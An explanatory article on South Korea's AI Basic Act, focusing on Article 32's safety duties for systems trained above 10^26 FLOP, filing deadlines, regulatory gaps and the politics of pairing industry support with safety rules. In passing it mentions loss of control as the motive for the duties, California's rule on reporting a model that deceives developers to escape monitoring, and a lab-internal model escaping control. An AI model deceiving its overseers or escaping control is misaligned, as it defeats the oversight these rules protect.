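# Safety duties for frontier AI in South Korea's AI Basic Act

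## How one law came to hold industry support and safety rules

South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust (Act No. 20676), better known as the AI Basic Act. It came into force on 22 January 2026. Most of its articles concern the state, providing for a national AI strategy, a presidential committee and many support measures for Korean industry. A smaller group sets duties for companies. They must label AI-generated content, manage risks in sensitive fields such as health care and lending and, if they train the very largest AI systems, identify and reduce the dangers of those systems. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the ministry) both runs the support programmes and enforces the duties.

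The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law first, in 2024, but chose to phase it in over several years. Korea was therefore the first country to bring such a law fully into effect, according to the daily newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문, *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*).

### Nineteen bills

The first bill reached the National Assembly in July 2020, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024). A more comprehensive one followed in 2021. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* gives the 2021 bill's title as the Bill on Fostering Artificial Intelligence and Creating a Foundation of Trust, which already paired industry support with trust, as the present law does. Progress stalled around the general election of April 2024, and pending bills lapsed when the Assembly's term ended that May.

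Members of the new Assembly started again and introduced nineteen bills, according to the ministry and the press. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm publication that names the sponsors, lists five bills from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two sponsored jointly by members of both camps. The Assembly's science and ICT committee combined the bills into one text and approved it unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

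Members of the judiciary committee, which reviews bills from other committees before a floor vote, disagreed about the scope of the law and about copyright in AI training data, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Some also objected to a clause, new in the merged text, that let the ministry conduct fact-finding investigations. The ministry replied that later legislation could settle the open questions, and the committee passed the bill on 17 December. The investigation clause remained in the law as Article 40.

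On 26 December the full Assembly voted 260 to 1 in favour, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law earlier that month and the Assembly had impeached him, so such broad agreement was not a given. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and left a year for preparation.

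Foreign models partly explain why legislators put support and safety rules into one statute. In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, Sangchul Park (2023), a law professor at Seoul National University, describes the Korean bills before their merger as imitations of the EU's law, like those of Canada and Brazil. He calls this the "horizontal" approach, meaning one set of rules for AI as such instead of separate rules for medicine, finance and so on. In *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, Kyoungjin Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, instead sees the finished Act as a path between the European model and the American reliance on private initiative, with minimal regulation to promote competitiveness. 양 (2025), a Korean scholar of social security law, also finds a mixture in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, one that leans towards industry.

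The ministry also presented the rules themselves as a service to industry. When the bill passed, the minister, Yoo Sang-im, said that it would remove uncertainty for companies and prompt large-scale public and private investment. On this reasoning, firms invest more readily once they know what the law will require, so a light, clear safety duty belongs in a law that promotes the industry. This reasoning also helps explain how the bill won 260 votes with disputes still unsettled. "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told The Korea Herald in January 2026. He said it passed because the discussion needed a foundation.

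### What a basic act binds

"Basic act" is the literal translation of *gibonbeop* (기본법), but the official Korean translation guidelines prefer "framework act". Both names are therefore used in English, as a translator's note explains in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Korea has many such laws. A basic act sets the direction of policy for a whole field, names the responsible bodies and leaves much of the detail to other instruments. Korea needed one for AI because policy had been scattered across ministries, and Financial News (2026) describes coordinating those ministries as the Act's core purpose.

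Under Article 5, AI matters follow the Act unless another statute contains special provisions, and legislators who write or amend other statutes are to keep them consistent with it. Digital Today calls the Act a "higher-level law", which fits its role but not its rank, because a basic act is an ordinary statute. The Assembly can depart from it in a later law, and a specific rule in, say, medical device legislation takes priority in its own field.

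The Act's coordinating role has since become more concrete. On 6 November 2026, Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chair of the presidential AI committee, said that ministries would get a common legislative direction centred on the Act (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). According to 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026), the government intends to rely first on the Act and existing laws, and to write separate statutes only for gaps such as defence and security. Defence is a gap because Article 4 excludes it from the Act.

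Below the statute lie three further layers, and they do not all have the same force:

- The **enforcement decree** is binding law. The president issues it after the Cabinet has considered it, within limits that the Act sets. This one is Presidential Decree No. 36053, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.
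- A **notice** comes from the minister. Korean courts treat a notice as binding on companies where a statute or decree delegates the matter to it, and otherwise as an internal rule of the administration. The safety notice, which specifies how developers of the largest systems are to meet their duties, belongs to this layer.
- **Guidelines** do not bind. They contain checklists and examples. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists five subjects for them: how to determine whether a system is high-impact, what operators must do, impact assessments, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of advanced AI.

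Article 32 of the Act places safety duties on developers and providers of systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but leaves the amount to the decree. The notice and the guidelines deal with method. The government can therefore raise or lower the threshold without a vote in the Assembly, and a company cannot tell from the Act alone whether it is covered. One industry representative complained of having to study the decree, notice and guidelines side by side to work out which case applies, in ZDNet Korea's *규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026).

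### The six chapters

When promulgated, the Act had 43 articles in six chapters. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), summarises each article. ITIF is a Washington think tank that approves of the Act's industrial policy and dislikes most of its duties, so its summaries are more useful here than its opinions of the law.

Chapter I (Articles 1 to 5) sets out the law's purpose, definitions and scope, which extends to foreign companies whose AI affects Korea. Under Chapter II (Articles 6 to 12), the ministry draws up an AI master plan every three years, and a committee under the president approves it. The committee can recommend changes to laws, and the responsible ministry must then plan how to carry them out. The chapter also provides for an AI policy centre and the AI Safety Institute, which analyses risks and develops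 evaluation methods.

Chapter III (Articles 13 to 26) contains the Act's main measures to promote AI. The state may fund research and development, supports technical standards, and must build a platform that provides companies with training data. It helps businesses and public bodies adopt AI, gives small and medium-sized firms priority in support, and backs start-ups. Other articles concern specialists from Korea and abroad, expansion into foreign markets, regional AI clusters, sites where firms can test products, and data centres. The last article provides for an industry association that can receive subsidies. ITIF puts the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, up from 3.3 trillion the year before, though the Act is not the only source of that money.

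Chapter IV (Articles 27 to 36) begins with ethical principles, voluntary ethics committees inside companies and universities, and help with voluntary certification. Companies' obligations start at Article 31. They cover transparency (31), the safety of systems above the computation threshold (32), checking whether a system counts as high-impact (33), the responsibilities that follow if it does (34), assessing its effects on basic rights (35) and, for large foreign providers, having a representative in Korea (36). Firms are only expected to make an effort to carry out the Article 35 assessment.

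Chapter V (Articles 37 to 41) covers funding, statistics, delegation and the ministry's power to investigate and to order a firm to stop or correct a violation. Chapter VI (Articles 42 and 43) sets a criminal penalty for officials and others who leak confidential business information, and administrative fines of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars) for companies.

### How much of the Act is promotion?

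Two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man told reporters that about 80 percent or more of its articles were there to promote the AI industry, offering this as evidence that the law was not designed to regulate (ZDNet Korea, *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"*, 2026). Readers can check the figure against the official English list of articles (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025), but the result depends on which articles they count as promotion.

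| What counts as promotion | Articles | Share of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III only | 14 | 33% |
| Chapter III, plus the master plan, committee, policy centre, funding and statistics (Articles 6–11, 37, 38) | 22 | 51% |
| Everything except duties on firms, investigations and fines (Articles 31–36, 40, 43) | 35 | 81% |
| Everything except duties on firms (Articles 31–36) | 37 | 86% |

Kim's figure holds only if every article that places no duty on companies counts as industry promotion, including those on definitions, ethical principles and the AI Safety Institute. Reaching 90 percent would mean treating at most four articles as regulation. About a third of the articles support industry directly, or about half on a generous reading. A later amendment, promulgated on 20 January 2026, added three articles to Chapter III, which raised the direct share slightly to 17 of 46 articles, or 37 percent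 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

Counting articles gives only a rough measure of the balance between industry support and safety rules. Article 13 is in the promotion chapter but covers research on safety functions and privacy protection. Article 32, one of 43 articles, contains all the rules for the most powerful systems. Many support articles authorise spending without requiring it. Kim Hyun-soo, who heads an academic society for AI services, warned that Articles 16 to 19 could have no practical effect unless the private sector pressed the government hard, according to ZDNet Korea's *김현수 한국AI서비스학회장 "AI 기본법, 규제 아닌 기술 개발 촉진법 돼야"* (2026).

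The purpose clause, Article 1, fits the official description less well than one might expect. In CSET's translation, it lists the protection of human rights and dignity first, then quality of life, and only then national competitiveness. It pursues these aims through rules for AI's "sound development" and for trust, in the same order as the Act's title. Article 6 gives the master plan the aims of promoting AI technology and industry and strengthening competitiveness, and does not mention rights. The Act's stated aims and most of its working provisions therefore lean towards industry, but Article 1 does so less than the provisions that follow it. A lawyer arguing for a strict reading of the safety duties would start from Article 1.

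### Three regulated classes, and one that depends on arithmetic

The duties in Chapter IV apply to three classes of AI. Generative AI produces text, sound, images or video by imitating the structure of its input data, and its providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label the output. High-impact AI is used in specified fields where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The Act lists ten such fields, including drinking water, nuclear safety, hiring and the assessment of pupils, and the decree can add others. High-performance AI is the ministry's term for the systems covered by Article 32, which are defined mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the duties for these systems exist because highly advanced AI might escape human control and seriously harm society.

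Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Korean news reports often write the unit as "FLOPS", which elsewhere means operations per second. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each sustains per second, times the training time in seconds. The decree's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and 100,000 chips reach it in less than twelve days.

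Legislators who want to regulate dangerous capabilities have good reasons to set thresholds by the number of operations used in training. Among models built in similar ways, more computation, together with more data, has tended to improve performance in a fairly regular way. A developer knows the figure before training begins, because it has to buy or rent the chips, whereas capability tests need a finished model and some agreement on what to test. A high threshold also spares small firms without a special exemption, which suits a law that gives them priority elsewhere. Like Korea's law, the EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26.

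ITIF points out that compute measures the resources spent on a model rather than what happens when people use it, that fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's impact with little extra computation, and that better chips and algorithms make any fixed threshold out of date. ITIF would drop the threshold and have the AI Safety Institute test systems after release. That would be late if the worry is loss of control, but the technical points still hold. The decree partly addresses them by adding two conditions, which ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026) reports alongside the threshold. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and there must be concern that it will affect basic rights widely and seriously. Because a system must meet all three conditions, the added two can exempt a harmless model above 10^26 but can't extend the duties to a dangerous one below it.

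## What the Act requires of the largest AI systems

Article 32 is the only article written specifically for the most powerful AI systems. Paragraph 1 applies to systems whose cumulative training compute reaches the threshold in the enforcement decree. It requires their operators to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, and to set up a risk-management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety incidents. Paragraph 2 requires operators to submit the results to the minister. Paragraph 3 directs the minister to issue a notice on how to carry out these tasks and file the results.

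The article doesn't list dangers, set a deadline or specify a test that a system has to pass. Those details belong in the rules made under the Act. The decree has been in force since January 2026, but the safety notice that paragraph 3 calls for was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance (BSA) sent the ministry its comments. BSA is a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, so it has an interest in lighter duties, but its comments are useful because they go through the draft clause by clause.

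In the meantime, companies have had the ministry's non-binding safety guidelines. The ministry published them on the day the Act took effect and may revise them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*. Lawyers who summarise the guidelines often write that a developer "must" do something, but this is only what the ministry expects unless the Act, the decree or a final notice also requires it.

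### The test for high-performance AI

To fall under the decree's safety duties, a system must meet the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of serious harm. Korean press reports, such as one in Financial News in September 2026, usually shorten the last condition to a risk to fundamental rights. BSA's Korean summary describes it more fully as a risk of wide-ranging and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights. The fuller wording is more useful to readers worried about physical catastrophe because it lists life and physical safety first.

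BSA's summary explicitly says that a system must meet all three conditions, as does Andrew Eichen, a lawyer who analysed the final decree and guidelines for the privacy association IAPP in 2026. Officials were less precise at their January briefing. The broadcaster SBS reported that the ministry would consider a system's design goals and degree of risk together with its compute, which could mean that a high score on one factor offsets a low score on another. That would not be possible if a system must meet every condition. Some confusion may also come from the drafts of September 2025, which Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes as covering systems above the compute threshold "or otherwise designated" as high-risk.

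Only the compute condition has a numerical threshold, and the draft notice explains how to calculate the total. Developers add up all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. They may leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to improving the system's performance. An abandoned training run is easy to exclude on this basis. Training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify, since it may not improve the model's scores on ordinary tasks. BSA complains that the draft does not define a substantial contribution, and a developer just above the threshold would have good reason to argue for every exclusion. According to Baker Botts, the 2025 draft guidelines offered three ways to measure the total: a theoretical estimate, statistical methods based on measurement,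 and hardware logs.

The threshold is a cumulative total of 10^26 operations, as the US law firm Cooley correctly states, but two errors about it are common in English. Eichen, who is otherwise careful, gives it as 10^26 operations "per second", a rate that would take a hundred billion chips running at once at 10^15 operations per second each. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of Korea's, though other summaries claim the two are the same. In the EU, it is up to the provider of a model above the threshold to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

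The decree gives no measure for its other two conditions. What counts as "state-of-the-art" changes over time, so a system could meet that condition in the year of its release and fail it two years later without having become any safer. The harm condition is circular. A developer has to judge how serious a system's risks are to find out whether Article 32 applies, but the duty to assess risks begins only once it does. In practice, the developer makes the first judgement itself, before receiving any instructions on how to make it.

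BSA also wants the ministry to apply Article 32 to models rather than systems, since compute is a property of the model. Article 2 of the Act defines an AI system as one that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions with some degree of autonomy. A model is the trained component inside a system, and a single language model can be used in hundreds of systems, from translation tools to chatbots. Applying Article 32 to models makes sense for measuring compute, but the harm condition fits systems better, because the same model can be harmless in a translation tool and dangerous when it has access to a power grid.

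### What a developer has to do and write down

Eichen gives the most detailed English account of the guidelines. Developers first identify risks, drawing on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. They document the result and update it every quarter. They then assess each risk's severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. A multidisciplinary group independent of the development, business and marketing teams should do this work.

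To mitigate risks, the developer first ranks them, then designs measures for each and puts the plan through an approval process that becomes stricter as the risk rises. After applying the measures, it repeats the assessment to see whether they worked. This last step is the most demanding, at least on paper, because it requires evidence that the measures reduced the risk.

The developer defines in advance what counts as an incident, watches for early warning signs and appoints a dedicated team. The team should be independent of the firm's business interests and able to call on outside experts. It needs written procedures for every stage from detection to later review, and everyone who works on the system has to learn them. Much of this will be familiar to large developers. Baker Botts notes that the 2025 drafts referred to the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, the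 EU's AI Act and Korean technical standards.

### Which dangers the rules name

According to Eichen, the guidelines list misuse, security vulnerabilities, errors, bias and "systemic risks" as things to look for. His examples of incidents include harmful or illegal outputs, leaks of personal information, major malfunctions and loss of control, which was the worry that led legislators to write Article 32.

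His account does not include biological weapons. A developer would have to count them as misuse or as a risk under the general definition in the draft notice, which defines risk as the possibility and severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Help with making a pathogen clearly fits that definition, but a developer that never tested for it could reply that neither the Act nor the guidelines called for such tests.

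The Act covers cyber risk in part. Security vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the developer's own system, while an AI system that attacks other people's computers would again come under misuse. In August 2026, ten members of the Assembly, led by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, proposed an amendment on the ground that the Act lacks separate safety management and a cyber-threat response for high-risk models, as 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. They overstated their case by saying the Act contains only general provisions on high-impact AI, which ignores Article 32. Their concern about cyber threats was reasonable, since Article 32 lets the developer decide which attacks to consider.

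A broad definition, unlike a list, covers dangers nobody had foreseen when the ministry wrote it, but it gives the ministry little to check a filing against.

### What has to be filed, and when

The filing periods come from the notice and the guidelines. They changed between the first drafts and the version published when the Act took effect.

| What happens | Drafts of September 2025 (Baker Botts) | Guidelines of January 2026 (Eichen) |
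|---|---|---|
| The developer finds that a system qualifies | Results within three months | Results within three months |
| A change raises the risk, or new risks emerge | Within one month | Within one month |
| A safety incident occurs | Within seven days | Within 24 hours, then follow-up reports at seven and 15 days |
| Nothing in particular | Yearly | None listed |

The period for the main filing starts when the developer determines that its system qualifies, not when it releases the system. A developer that is slow or reluctant to classify its system therefore delays every later step.

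The draft notice of August 2026 keeps the incident periods in the right-hand column. According to BSA, the developer must report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An account of its first response is due seven days after that report. A final account is due 15 days after the same report and must cover the cause, the extent of the damage, the removal of remaining risks and a plan to prevent a repeat.

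These periods are short by international standards. BSA compares them with Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which generally allows 15 days, but ten where someone may have died and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on frontier AI also allows 15 days, with a 24-hour limit only where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European comparison is imperfect because Article 73 covers high-risk systems. Providers of the largest general-purpose models come under Article 55, which requires reports "without undue delay" and sets no number of days. A flat 24 hours for every covered incident is still strict.

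The strictness of the 24-hour reporting duty depends on what counts as an incident. The draft defines one as a case in which a failure of the AI, or something similar, turns a risk into reality or seriously harms public safety. Since "risk" includes harm to fundamental rights, and the Korean constitution protects equality, privacy, reputation and property among others, BSA fears that firms would have to report ordinary errors. Eichen's examples partly support that fear because they include the accidental exposure of personal information. BSA also asks whether the 24 hours start when a firm suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred or has confirmed it, and would prefer confirmation. That would suit firms, but a company that investigates slowly would then report late.

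BSA's other argument, that firms might assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report, is less convincing. The draft defines risk by the harm involved, so firms would still have to report a danger they had left off an internal list.

The definition is also narrower than California's in one respect. Developers in California must report a model that deceives them to escape their control or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the Korean draft, deception that harms nobody is probably not an incident, but it could still count as a newly discovered risk, which the developer would have a month to report.

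### When one firm trains and another deploys

The Act divides companies into AI developers, which develop and provide AI, and AI-using operators, which build products or services on AI they obtain from others. Eichen explains that the duties on high-performance AI apply to the developer that trained the system. A firm that hires a contractor to do this work can count as the developer if it has enough control over the design. A company that only offers someone else's model to its customers has no duties under Article 32, though it may have to label the output or follow the rules on high-impact AI.

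Responsibility can move if that company changes the system substantially. Eichen's examples from the guidelines are:

- retraining a third or more of the parameters, the numerical values that a model learns (his text has "retaining", apparently a slip, since keeping the parameters changes nothing);
- fine-tuning that alters the system's scope or its risks;
- changing its architecture;
- integrating it with high-impact AI;
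- changing the conditions of deployment so that people can use it more widely.

According to BSA, the draft notice states the rule more narrowly. A company becomes responsible when its substantial modification brings a system under Article 32 that was previously outside it, and the company then takes on all of the duties. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The developer has no duties under Article 32 because its own model remains below the threshold, but the customer must assess risks across the entire life cycle, including the original training, in which it took no part. BSA points out that fine-tuning a model does not give the customer access to the original training data or test results.

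This objection is sound. BSA proposes that customers be responsible only for the risks their own changes create, and that those risks not pass automatically to the original developer. But nobody would then be responsible for risks already present in the base model unless the ministry also placed some duty on its developer. A better-targeted fix would require the developer to hand over its test results when a customer's work pushes the total training compute over the threshold.

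The draft also does not settle whether developers or deployers have to report incidents. Deployers see how people use a system, but the developer may learn of an accident only if a deployer tells it.

### The representative in Korea

Article 36 requires a foreign company without an office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds, which Cooley lists:

- total revenue above 1 trillion won (about 681 million US dollars) in the previous year;
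- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won in the previous year;
- more than a million daily users in Korea on average over the last three months of the previous year.

The foreign developer's representative submits the Article 32 results to the ministry and answers its inquiries. If the representative breaks these rules, the Act treats the breach as the developer's own, so the developer cannot pass the liability to its representative.

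These thresholds are based on commercial size, while Article 32 uses compute. The two will usually coincide, since a training run above 10^26 FLOP is expensive. But a well-funded laboratory with little revenue and few Korean users could release a qualifying system without having to appoint a representative in Korea. It would have the same safety duties, but the ministry would have no one in the country to contact about them.

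### From classification to filing: an example

Suppose an American developer with no office in Korea earns 3 trillion won a year and plans to sell a new model worldwide. The developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the main training run and 2.5 × 10^25 for later training, and abandoned another run after 1 × 10^25. Excluding the abandoned run, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. The model is the most advanced the firm has built. In the firm's own tests, it found and exploited flaws in widely used software, so the firm could hardly deny that it meets the harm condition. On 1 March the developer concludes that the model qualifies.

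For example, a foreign AI developer with revenue above 1 trillion won needs a representative in Korea. It can release its model on 10 March without waiting for the ministry, but the representative must submit the safety results by 1 June. These cover the risks identified, the assessments, the safeguards with evidence that they worked, and the incident-response system.

A Korean bank that then puts the model into a customer chatbot takes on no duties under Article 32. That could change if the bank let the model decide loan applications, because lending is a high-impact field and the guidelines treat such integration as a change that can make the bank responsible.

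For example, if on 1 July a developer gives its model the ability to operate other software, and its own assessment shows that the risk has risen, an update is due by 1 August. If staff learn at 9 a.m. on 10 September that users have used the model to attack a hospital's network, the first report is due by 9 a.m. the next day. If the developer files it then, the report on its first response is due on 18 September and the final report on 26 September.

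Whether these duties apply depends on the compute total calculated at the start. If the developer could show that 6 × 10^24 FLOP of the later training did not contribute substantially to performance, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^25. The developer would then have none of these duties for the model, even though its ability to break into software would be unchanged.

### What the duties leave out

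No one has to approve a high-performance system before its release. Paragraph 2 requires the developer to submit results but gives the minister no decision to make about them, and the three-month period lets the developer file well after launch. Under the guidelines, firms should reduce risks and apply stricter internal approval to serious ones, but Eichen reports no level of risk at which a firm must hold a system back. After a violation, the minister's powers are mainly corrective orders and small fines.

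Developers submit the results to the ministry, but Article 32 does not require them to publish any. Operators of high-impact AI, by contrast, must post the main points of their risk management and user protection on their websites. People in Korea can therefore learn more about the safeguards on a hiring tool than about those on the most powerful systems. California's frontier law does require large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

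The Act does not require an outside audit. The group that assesses the risks must be independent of the product teams, but all its members can be the developer's own employees. The developer may choose to bring in outside experts after an incident. Article 32 also does not require the developer to let Korea's AI Safety Institute test its system.

The deadlines for reporting incidents, including the 24-hour limit, have an uncertain legal basis. The Act requires operators to monitor and respond to incidents but does not mention reports. BSA says the draft notice newly creates the reporting duty. Paragraph 3 lets the notice cover only the methods of carrying out the duties and the submission of results. The ministry can argue that reporting is part of responding, but a company facing an order over a late report could argue that the minister had added a duty the Assembly never voted for.

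Article 32 does not protect employees who warn the authorities about a dangerous system or a misleading filing, and Eichen lists no such protection in the guidelines. California's law does protect such employees. The omission matters more in Korea because the ministry relies on what developers choose to classify and submit, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a compute total or risk assessment is wrong.

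The duties may also not cover systems that a company never offers to anyone. Eichen describes a developer as a firm that develops and provides AI. A foreign laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own research does not provide it to anyone and has no users in Korea, so it is doubtful that Article 32 applies. Such a model could still escape human control inside the laboratory.

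## Whether support for industry protects the safety duties or weakens them

Article 32 lets developers judge their own systems and gives the ministry no power to stop a release. The two main views of why this duty is so light both start from the fact that the Act's stated aims and most of its articles concern support for the AI industry. One view is that a light duty was the most that such a law could include, and that the government can make it stricter now that it exists. The other is that the safety rules will stay light, because the people who apply a law written mainly to help AI companies will keep putting growth first.

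Few people in Korea have argued either that support for industry protects the frontier safety duties in Article 32 or that it weakens them. Officials have come closest, when defending the Act. Most critics of the Act's tilt towards industry write about high-impact AI, personal data or human rights. Some of the strongest arguments about the Article 32 duties therefore have no known author, and should not be credited to critics who were discussing something else.

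### A law that both camps could vote for

A bill that supports research, start-ups and data centres as well as imposing duties can attract more support than one made up only of duties, which gives companies a reason to oppose it and legislators little to offer voters. In November 2024, as the parties neared agreement, the science and technology sectors were among those asking for the AI Basic Act, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The Assembly passed it almost unanimously a month later.

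Ryu Je-myung, a vice-minister of science and ICT, gave the official account of this bargain in a social media post soon after the Act took effect, which ZDNet Korea reported. He wrote that most of the articles support the development of AI, and that the articles on trust reflect an agreement between the parties and in society to secure the "necessary minimum" of safeguards. He did not say that the support measures won votes for Article 32, though that is a reasonable inference.

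The Assembly never voted on the frontier safety duties alone, so we can't tell from the vote whether they needed the support for industry to pass. The safety duties may also have helped the support measures pass. The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, had objected to an earlier bill called the Act on the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry. It warned of discrimination and surveillance and asked the Assembly to add human rights provisions, according to Park Cheol-eung's *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. While the Assembly was considering the later proposals, several civil society groups asked for clauses to mitigate risks and impose responsibility, as MLex's *South Korea AI law proposals lack safety measures, civil society groups warn* reports. If a bill with only support measures also met resistance,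 the industry's allies needed some safeguards to get their law, and supporters of stricter duties may have had more bargaining power than they used.

California passed a law devoted to frontier AI without a large package of industry support. But many of the companies concerned have their headquarters there, which gives the state's legislators an obvious reason to act. South Korea had no comparable company, and it is hard to see who would have spent years promoting a separate frontier bill in Seoul. It is therefore plausible that support for industry helped Article 32 become law, but nobody can show that a stronger article would have failed.

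### Few companies, few opponents

The Act's other duties affect many more businesses than the safety duty in Article 32. SBS reported a ministry estimate that about 1,800 of Korea's roughly 2,500 AI companies fall under the Act. The ministry's figure for Article 32 in January 2026 was zero, both in Korea and abroad. 박 reports in *세계 1호 ‘AI 기본법’ 시행… AI 생성물 워터마크 의무화* that the government described the safety duty as a limited rule for ultra-high-performance systems.

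Article 32's safety duties burden almost no one, so few people have a reason to campaign against them, and most complaints have been about other rules. In a survey mentioned by SBS, start-ups and other firms named the criteria for high-impact AI, demands for transparency about datasets, and labelling as burdens. Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. 안 describes several that would ease rules for business on labelling AI-generated content and using training data, but none that would relax Article 32.

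However, companies may have had no reason to fight a duty that did not yet apply to anyone. When the ministry consulted on the binding safety notice, BSA responded quickly, asking the ministry in August 2026 to postpone it. Small firms have objections too. ZDNet Korea reported that a representative of Startup Alliance, which supports start-ups, had already called the compute measure unworkable for whole systems.

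The number of affected firms alone is also a poor guide to their political strength. Five firms that each face a large cost may organise more than 1,800 firms that each face a small labelling cost, because each of the five has more to gain from lobbying. A narrow duty can pass easily and still meet strong opposition once companies have to comply. It would be more secure if it applied to a few large companies early on and they got used to complying.

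### Making the duty stricter without a vote

Because the decree sets the compute threshold, the Cabinet could, without the Assembly's approval, lower it to 10^25 FLOP or remove the condition that a system must use state-of-the-art technology. Without Article 32, the government would first have to pass a bill through the Assembly, probably after an accident.

This flexibility has already produced one stricter rule, which cut the time allowed for reporting a safety incident from seven days to 24 hours. The ministry made this change while promising industry minimal regulation, so it is the best evidence for the view that support for industry protects the safety duties. This evidence is incomplete, because guidelines are not binding and the notice was only a draft.

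Deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man's briefing on 20 January 2026 supports the idea of a safety duty that grows over time. He presented the law as a starting point for continued discussion, according to The Korea Herald, and called the rules for high-performance AI an advance provision for future systems, according to ZDNet Korea. He also repeated a phrase legislators had used when they passed the Act, *gaemun-balcha* (개문발차), which means setting off with the doors still open. ZDNet Korea quoted him as saying that the government would drive a little at a time, fill in what was missing and build social agreement. Two weeks earlier, an official at the National Information Society Agency, a state body, had similarly said that Korea should start and then improve. He was defending the Act in general and spoke of strict safeguards for high-impact fields.

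Kim did not say whether the improvements would make the rules stricter or lighter, and a starting point can lead to either. He spoke of smaller firms' worries and of working with industry and civil society, and said the goal was not to stop AI development through regulation. Ryu's post is more specific and less encouraging. He promised that Korea would not be the first country to apply any regulation. If the ministry keeps that promise, it can tighten Article 32 only where another government has already acted. That limit seems inconsistent with the officials' claim, also in The Korea Herald, that Korea was the first country to write safety obligations for frontier AI into law.

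The powers that let the government tighten the safety duties also let it loosen them. For example, the Cabinet could raise the compute threshold to 10^27 FLOP as quietly as it could lower it. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group to improve the Act, with members from universities, industry associations and civil society organisations. BSA takes part and expects the group to examine whether a compute threshold is still suitable, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them. BSA wants the notice to wait until the group has finished and the resulting amendments are final. The delay would favour companies, which until then would have only non-binding guidelines on how to carry out the duties.

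Officials also face less legal risk when they loosen the rules than when they tighten them. A company that receives an order can challenge a notice that goes beyond what the Act delegated, as it might with the 24-hour limit. Hardly anyone can challenge a notice for being too lenient, because a Korean citizen challenging an administrative measure normally has to show that it harms an interest the law protects. Someone worried about a future loss of control would find that very hard to show. Leaving the details to the ministry therefore protects the duty only if someone presses the ministry to use its discretion strictly.

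### A fresh look at Article 32 in September 2026

A debate in the United States drew new attention to the Korean provision. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, argued that companies should pace the development of the most powerful AI so that safety work could catch up. Four days later Financial News carried an article by the news agency Newsis that revisited the AI Basic Act in light of the debate. The reporter wrote that Korea had already drawn a "risk line" in January, beyond which additional duties apply.

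One would expect this if the protective view is correct. When the issue became urgent, a legal duty already existed, so officials did not have to invent a category of dangerous systems or find a legal basis for asking developers about them. A journalist could point to a provision that most of the public had probably never heard of.

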